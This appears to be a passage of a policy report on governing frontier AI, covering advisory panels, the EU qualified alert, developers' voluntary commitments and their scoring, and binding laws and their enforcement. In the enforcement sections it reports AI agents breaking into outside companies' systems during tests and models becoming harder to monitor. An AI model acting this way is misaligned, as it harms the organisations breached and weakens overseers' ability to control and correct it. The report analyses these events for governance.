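British ministers have mostly cited the report as an authority. Kyle, then the technology secretary, sent the first full edition to the chair of the Commons science committee on 29 January 2025 (Kyle, 2025). When he renamed AISI the next month, he cited the report as a reason to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The report had a useful influence here, though Kyle was not obliged to follow it.

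The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider membership and a similar limitation. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. Members serve as individuals rather than government representatives and write an annual report for a UN meeting on AI governance. The founding resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and excludes military uses of AI. Countries without a frontier developer or a well-funded institute may gain most from the panel because it gives them a source of expertise that no single government or company controls.

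### The EU's qualified alert

The European Union gives its advisers a formal way to start a legal process. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The EU's AI Act sets out the procedure in several articles:

1. **Article 68** creates the panel. The Commission chooses members for their expertise and their independence from AI providers. One of their tasks is to warn of systemic risks, which are roughly dangers from the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU.
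2. **Article 90** lets the panel send an alert on either of two grounds. It must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for the systemic-risk category, which carries extra duties. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact point for the provider.
3. The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then use its powers to assess the matter.
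4. Under **Article 91**, it can request documents and other information from the provider. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the experts need for their work.
5. Under **Article 92**, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the Board. An alert about a concrete risk is one of the reasons for doing so that the article mentions. The Commission can appoint members of the panel to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model, including its source code.
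6. Under **Article 93**, the Commission can request that the provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission does not have to take any of the last three steps, and it can investigate without an alert. But an alert from the panel's experts gives it a reasoned suspicion about a particular model, and it can compel the provider to answer its requests under threat of fines. If the Commission did nothing and the model later caused harm, it would have to explain why it had ignored a formal warning from its own experts.

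De Zoete and Burnikell warned Burnham but gave him no new power to investigate the warning. He could ask Anthropic for the redacted evidence, but the company could refuse.

Their warning would still have fitted badly into the EU procedure. They described a trend across several companies, but the panel has to identify a particular model. The AI Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. AISI was most worried about that period, when a company may be using an unreleased model to build the next one. A qualified alert is better suited to reporting a known dangerous ability in a released model than to giving early warning of an industry-wide trend.

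### Warning too early or too late

Scientists advising on a new danger can raise a false alarm or miss a real threat, and avoiding one mistake makes the other more likely. In 1976 American health officials feared that a strain of swine flu found at an army base would cause a pandemic, so the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, some of those vaccinated developed a rare nerve disorder, and the episode damaged confidence in later vaccination campaigns.

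British experts underestimated the danger of BSE, or mad cow disease. In 1989 a government working party advised that the disease was most unlikely to affect people, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this advice was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the caveat. In 1996 they announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people, which has killed more than 170 in Britain.

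The International AI Safety Report calls the same problem in AI an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they understand a risk may impose rules that do not work, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive first. De Zoete and Burnikell think waiting is especially dangerous with recursive self-improvement, because the clearest evidence would be the acceleration itself.

This is a good argument for preparing early, but a claim that proof will come only when it is too late could support almost any precaution against almost any danger. AISI's warning is stronger because some evidence already exists, including METR's estimate and the growing share of research that AI does. But the passages Burnham read to MPs contained no probabilities, so his audience could not tell whether "highly uncertain" meant a one-in-ten chance or something closer to even.

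Ministers can limit the harm from a false alarm by starting with measures that would be worth having anyway. Incident reporting and independent checks, two of Burnham's guardrails, would help with ordinary security failures even if AI research never accelerated sharply. They would also produce better evidence. A long halt to frontier development would be much more expensive if AISI was wrong, so it needs a stronger case.

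Advisers can also decide beforehand what would change their advice. AISI could publish a short list of warning signs, such as a model that completes a whole research project without human help, or a developer that can no longer review most of the code its systems write. Ministers could then agree what they would do when each sign appeared. Some uncertainty would remain, and AISI would need developers to tell it what was happening inside their laboratories. But a prime minister who received a second letter would find it harder to dispute whether the evidence was strong enough.

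## Have developers kept their voluntary commitments?

Developers have kept some of their voluntary commitments, mostly those that cost little or help sell their products. They have a weaker record on expensive ones, such as pausing work on a model they cannot make safe. Other commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. Britain still relies on voluntary commitments. After warning Andy Burnham in November 2026, AISI was preparing standards that developers would be free to ignore.

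### What the companies promised

President Joe Biden's White House obtained the first major set of promises in July 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe eight commitments. The companies said they would:

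- test their models for dangers before release, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and with one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy)
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can do, their limits and their safety tests
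- research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy
- support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

These promises were to last until laws on the same subjects took effect. The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have released a new model that the promises did not cover. In September the White House changed the wording for the new signatories so that it covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

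Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. The 16 signatories included the largest American developers, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set its own limits on the risks it would accept. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those limits.

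President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed in 2023 and 2024, did not. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the one-page document, which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
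2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The third layer goes further than the 2023 promises, which had outsiders test models but not the company's own controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the public may struggle to compare two companies' results. The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that they remain voluntary for now.

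### The case for relying on promises

Governments can secure voluntary commitments quickly. Biden's officials had promises from seven companies eight months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, whereas the EU took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. The Seoul commitments also cover companies in China, the Gulf, Europe and the United States, and no single legislature controls what all of them do at home.

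Companies can revise a promise when the science changes, whereas a law written in early 2026 that required a particular hacking test would soon have been out of date. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of reaching the same goal and aim for more than minimising their legal risk. Developers' safety frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

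A developer may also be more open with a body that cannot punish it. OpenAI might not have shown an enforcement agency the safeguard prototypes it gave AISI. But a well-written law can preserve some of this openness. For example, American pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA scheme get limited protection from penalties.

The main danger is that a promise makes a company look responsible without changing what it does. A government may then think it has dealt with the risk and put off writing a law. To judge how often this happens, someone has to check what the companies did.

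### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays people who find flaws in its AI systems. They looked for answers in documents that the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and gave a source for each score. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

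| Company | Share of questions with a "yes" |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies scored 53% on average. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed two months later. The extra two months probably explain little of this difference, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the researchers scored them. The early signatories may already have been working in the way the commitments described.

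Companies did best on commitments that also served their own interests. All 16 published information about what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

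Companies scored lowest on average for protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results section, but the company scores they report can average no more than 17%. Companies scored highest, with an average of 92%, for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images. Many earned full marks only because they made no models that produce either. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

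A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its commitment, not that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never said they would publish proof, and a company that guards its weights well has a good reason not to describe its security in detail. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta, for example, received a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

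The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to fulfil it. This would help outsiders tell new measures from old ones, though the companies would still be describing their own conduct.

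The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline and required a document. Twenty companies signed, and METR counted twelve that had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the French summit. A published framework can still be weak. That same month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded the safety practices of eight developers, and none scored above a C+. The institute's reviewers judged whether the practices were good enough, which is a stricter standard than whether a company had kept its commitments.

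### Missing access and late reports

One of the earliest disputes was over AISI's access to models. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the institute test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked DSIT whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". AISI later gained access to many unreleased models, so the companies may have been slow rather than unwilling, but the British government had no way to hurry them.

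Some developers have published safety reports late or not at all, although this should be an easier commitment to keep, since a company that has tested its model already has the results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, and published a short one about three weeks later. It said the first release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would publish a revised version within three months, but did so after six.

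These cases show how easily a company can reinterpret a promise that has become inconvenient, by calling a release experimental or deciding that a model falls outside the definition. A regulator could overrule such an interpretation, while the White House and the organisers of the Seoul summit could only object. The cases are not evidence that any of the models was dangerous.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

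Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level would need. It was potentially one of the most expensive commitments in the industry, because it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the protections fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer).

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

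Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provisions for outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them. Anthropic (2026) said the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Three further versions took effect between April and the end of May.

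Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promise was worth anything.

Anthropic changed its safety policy openly, and there is no public evidence that it had already reached the point at which the old version required a pause. Its argument about competitors is also serious, because pausing alone would not have stopped other developers from training a dangerous model. Outsiders may learn more from its risk reports than they did from the old policy.

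But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew this one as the disadvantage grew. Changing the pledge publicly was better than breaking it secretly, but ministers who had counted on it still lost it. Companies can revise voluntary commitments, which is a good reason to prefer them while testing methods are changing, but this also lets a company drop the parts that would restrain it most.

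### Companies that held back anyway

Developers have sometimes delayed releasing a model when no law required them to. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November. By then two researchers from Brown University had published a copy of their own.

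Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic put Claude on sale the following March, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, since it could not take the weights back once people had downloaded them, and released the model the next month.

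Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause when it announced a six-week delay in November 2026, so a company can evidently choose to wait without having promised to.

These delays slowed the companies down and probably cost them money, so they are better evidence of good intentions than a signature on an accord. But each company decided for itself how long to wait and what counted as safe enough. Some delays that look voluntary also involve government pressure, as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 did.

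### Why a costly promise is hard to keep alone

Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each needs three more months to make its model safe. If both wait, neither falls behind and the public gets two safer models. If only one waits, it can lose customers, investors and perhaps some researchers to its rival, and the public still faces the danger from the rival's model. Each would prefer that both wait, but neither can easily see what the other is doing in its laboratory.

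The problem grows with the number of developers, because a single company that refuses to wait can spoil the agreement for the rest. Developers also have little time to wait, because closed models lead open-weight ones by only a few months in hacking ability. A closed-model developer that stopped for half a year could lose most of that lead even if its American rivals stopped too.

Even under competition, developers may keep promises that serve their own interests without enforcement. A bank may prefer to buy from a developer whose model has passed outside tests, and a company that protects its weights also protects its most valuable property. Competition is more likely to undermine promises that mostly benefit the public, such as a long pause or the disclosure of an embarrassing failure.

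Developers could solve much of the problem by agreeing to wait together, but competition law makes this risky. Under the Accord, the companies will meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Lawmakers can impose the same delay without this antitrust risk, but only on companies within their jurisdiction.

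### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry also tried to restrain its members without penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most of the public did not distinguish between companies, so one careless company could damage all of them.

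In 1989 the chemical industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not set pollution levels. Each company chose its own targets and sent the association an annual assessment of its progress. When King and Lenox studied the results a decade later in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any company for falling short. It had little power to punish its members, partly because of antitrust rules.

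King and Lenox wanted to know whether members cut pollution faster than other companies. They used records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and the type of product it made, and compared the prediction with the real figure:

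relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than similar plants. If its score fell from one year to the next, it was improving faster than they were.

Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in their sectors, perhaps because they had more to gain from its reputation. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some of King and Lenox's calculations they improved more slowly. This gap was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. The study is good evidence that the programme did not help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

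Comparing members of Responsible Care with non-members showed that the programme was not working. Members' progress alone would have suggested that it was, because toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. No study of AI commitments includes an equivalent comparison.

King and Lenox acknowledged that members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at the start, and that the study did not cover accidents or workers' safety. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that the companies that chose to join may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their pollution, and that the calculation allowing for lasting differences depended on the few plants that changed membership status.

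Their own study followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they used data on each company's other plants. Political pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, might push its owner to join without directly changing pollution at the same company's plant in Louisiana. They also found no reduction in pollution on average. In some estimates, members' toxic air pollution per worker was 7–9% higher than that of comparable non-members.

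The industry responded to the criticism by introducing outside checks and a system for disciplining companies. King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that the changes seemed to have helped, but later research was less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants before and after outside certification became compulsory in 2005, and found no clear average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found a similar result for accidents.

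The Accord relies on outside auditors, who can confirm that a company follows its own procedures even when those procedures are too weak to prevent harm. An auditor who tests whether the controls stop a model from hacking would provide better evidence than one who checks that the company has a policy against hacking.

The American nuclear industry seems to have done better. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who thought its self-regulation had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The industry had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish those that failed to cooperate. The industry's own safety body twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

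Frontier AI also has few leading companies, but they compete fiercely, and there is no federal regulator that an auditor could send a bad report to under the Accord. Outsiders have nothing like the chemical industry's emissions records. King and Lenox could check whether chemical companies had kept a voluntary promise only because American law required those companies to report their emissions.

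## What do binding laws on frontier AI require, and have they been enforced?

The first binding laws on frontier AI mostly turn promises that developers had already made into legal duties. Companies must assess their largest models for serious dangers, describe how they manage those dangers, and report accidents. The laws in the EU, South Korea, California and New York do not require a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. The EU has the strongest powers of the four, but the European Commission could not use them until 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent companies many questions but had not fined anyone.

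### Which models the laws cover

Lawmakers needed a way to pick out the most capable models before anyone had tested them, and they chose the amount of computing that goes into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Developers can estimate the total with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns from the tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

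That is just over the EU's main threshold. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, which the European Commission has published online, the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each do a million billion operations a second would take just under 12 days to reach that total. The Act calls such a model a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission but can argue that the model is not dangerous enough to belong in the category. The Commission can also add a model that used less computing, because of its abilities or its reach.

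The European Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to classify models as general-purpose, provided they can generate language. South Korea, California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. California and New York also apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### What developers have to do

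In the EU, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. RGPD's *Article 55*, a compliance website's copy of the law, sets out the further duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it
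- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, from theft and attack

The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. The AI Office must keep companies' trade secrets confidential, so the public will learn less from these duties than officials do.

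California took nearly the opposite approach, relying on publication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

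SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable by requiring it to follow its own framework. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

Californian developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, so an AI agent that broke into a company's servers without hurting anyone might not count. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

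Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, the act closely resembles California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Computing power alone does not put a system in this group, because the ministry also considers how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people.

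| Law | Start date | Main threshold | Reports and publication | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Incident reports and documents to the AI Office; public summary of training material | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
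| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other criteria | Results of risk management to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | Public framework and model reports; incident reports to the state | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | Public framework; incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

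Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### How big could a fine be?

The maximum EU fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a developer with turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

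The other laws have much smaller penalties. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry can fine a company for breaching its safety duties only if the company disobeys an order to correct the breach.

A company that expects to gain hundreds of millions of dollars by releasing a model early will hardly change its plans to avoid a $1 million penalty. A small fine can still have some effect, because banks and governments may not want to buy from a developer with a record of breaking safety law, and a lawsuit can make internal documents public.

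### The code is optional and the duties are not

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify exactly how. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill in the detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

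A company that follows the safety chapter writes a safety framework, gives the AI Office a report on each model and normally brings in outside evaluators. The chapter also sets deadlines for first reporting an incident: two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. OpenAI emailed the Australian government about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it.

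Signing the code is voluntary, but *Article 55* requires a developer that does not sign to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The main difference is that a signatory can point to a method that officials have already accepted, while a company outside the code has to persuade them that its own method is good enough.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta may have a point about some details, but refusing did not free it from the underlying duties. (More than 180 organisations have signed a different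 EU code, on labelling content that AI has produced.)

### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office two days before enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in AI companies. It can interview a company's employees during an investigation and, in the most serious cases, cut off the company's access to the EU market.

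The AI Office took its first formal step within a month, when it requested information from developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because Mätzler's firm represents developers and saw the process at first hand. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release, and the other covered copyright and training material.

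Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the safety questions went to about ten companies and the copyright questions to about 20, including Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq gives a figure of more than 30 for the copyright questions alone, but that looks more like the total for both. Officials need to know what a developer does to judge whether it is breaking the law, so a request for information is not an accusation.

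The Commission also had specific incidents to ask about. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had got into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Euronews report that officials found these documents insufficient and used their formal powers.

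The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had been reporting incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases affected Europe. It had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

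That last remark shows a weakness in any reporting duty, which is that a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The threat of a fine does not improve the developer's monitoring software, but it may make the company spend more on monitoring. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the two developers had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

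On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources in reporting that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies.

After four months, it is too early to call the absence of fines a failure, because the Commission has to gather evidence and hear a company's defence before penalising it. The Commission has already obtained information that developers had not volunteered, but its questions will look rather ineffective if no action follows. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

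The Commission may also struggle to check the answers. The AI Office had about 125 staff when The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported on the dispute over its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups also told EU leaders in a letter that the strictest duties depend largely on companies' own declarations. They want officials to be able to independently verify claims about computing power and test results.

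### Does the EU law reach a model that escapes during a test?

The summer's incidents raised a legal problem because they happened during testing. As IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out, the Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, argued that this exclusion left Europeans unprotected during testing.

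The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said officials could enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

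Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in development. The Commission's case would be strongest if an escaped agent ran on a model already on sale. It would be weaker if the model was unreleased, and weakest if the developer had never sold anything in Europe.

Some internal uses may bring a model under the law before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says its guidance covers models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company could hardly call a model experimental if it was using the model to run customer service. It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies to a model that helps to build the next one, and a court may have to decide.

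This also matters for developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test. If the law does not apply until a model goes on sale, the Commission cannot deal with this danger, one of the few that developers have already shown to be real.

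### Enforcement in South Korea and the United States

South Korea's science ministry promised companies at least a year without fines after the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, to give them time to learn the rules. Fines are therefore unlikely before 2027. The grace period makes more sense for a small company that has to work out whether the Act applies to it than for the handful of developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

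In an early dispute under California's SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. SB 53 lets the state attorney general take a developer to court for breaking commitments that were previously only promises, but vague wording may still get the developer out of trouble.

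American states are likely to keep acting on AI faster than the federal government. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI-related bills across 46 state legislatures, most of them not about frontier safety. Virkkunen said in November that several states were also investigating recent incidents.

### Two federal bills

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The American AI Security Act would come closest to a licence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026, a week after the midterm elections. It would require developers to do much of what President Trump's June order asked them to do voluntarily.

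According to MeriTalk, the review would work like this:

1. The Commerce Department writes rules that define which models are covered, in coordination with the NSA and other bodies.
2. Before a covered model's first release, or after a substantial change to it, the developer gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber-attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can take another 30 days if necessary.
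4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer can go ahead.

The bill clearly improves on the June order by covering weapons risks that the order left out. Its deadline also stops officials from holding up a model indefinitely, but an agency with too few testers might run out of time and let a dangerous model through. The review happens before release, so it would not have prevented the escapes during testing.

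The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure. Its original sponsors were Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill after the elections and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, the danger that AISI's directors warned Andy Burnham about. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

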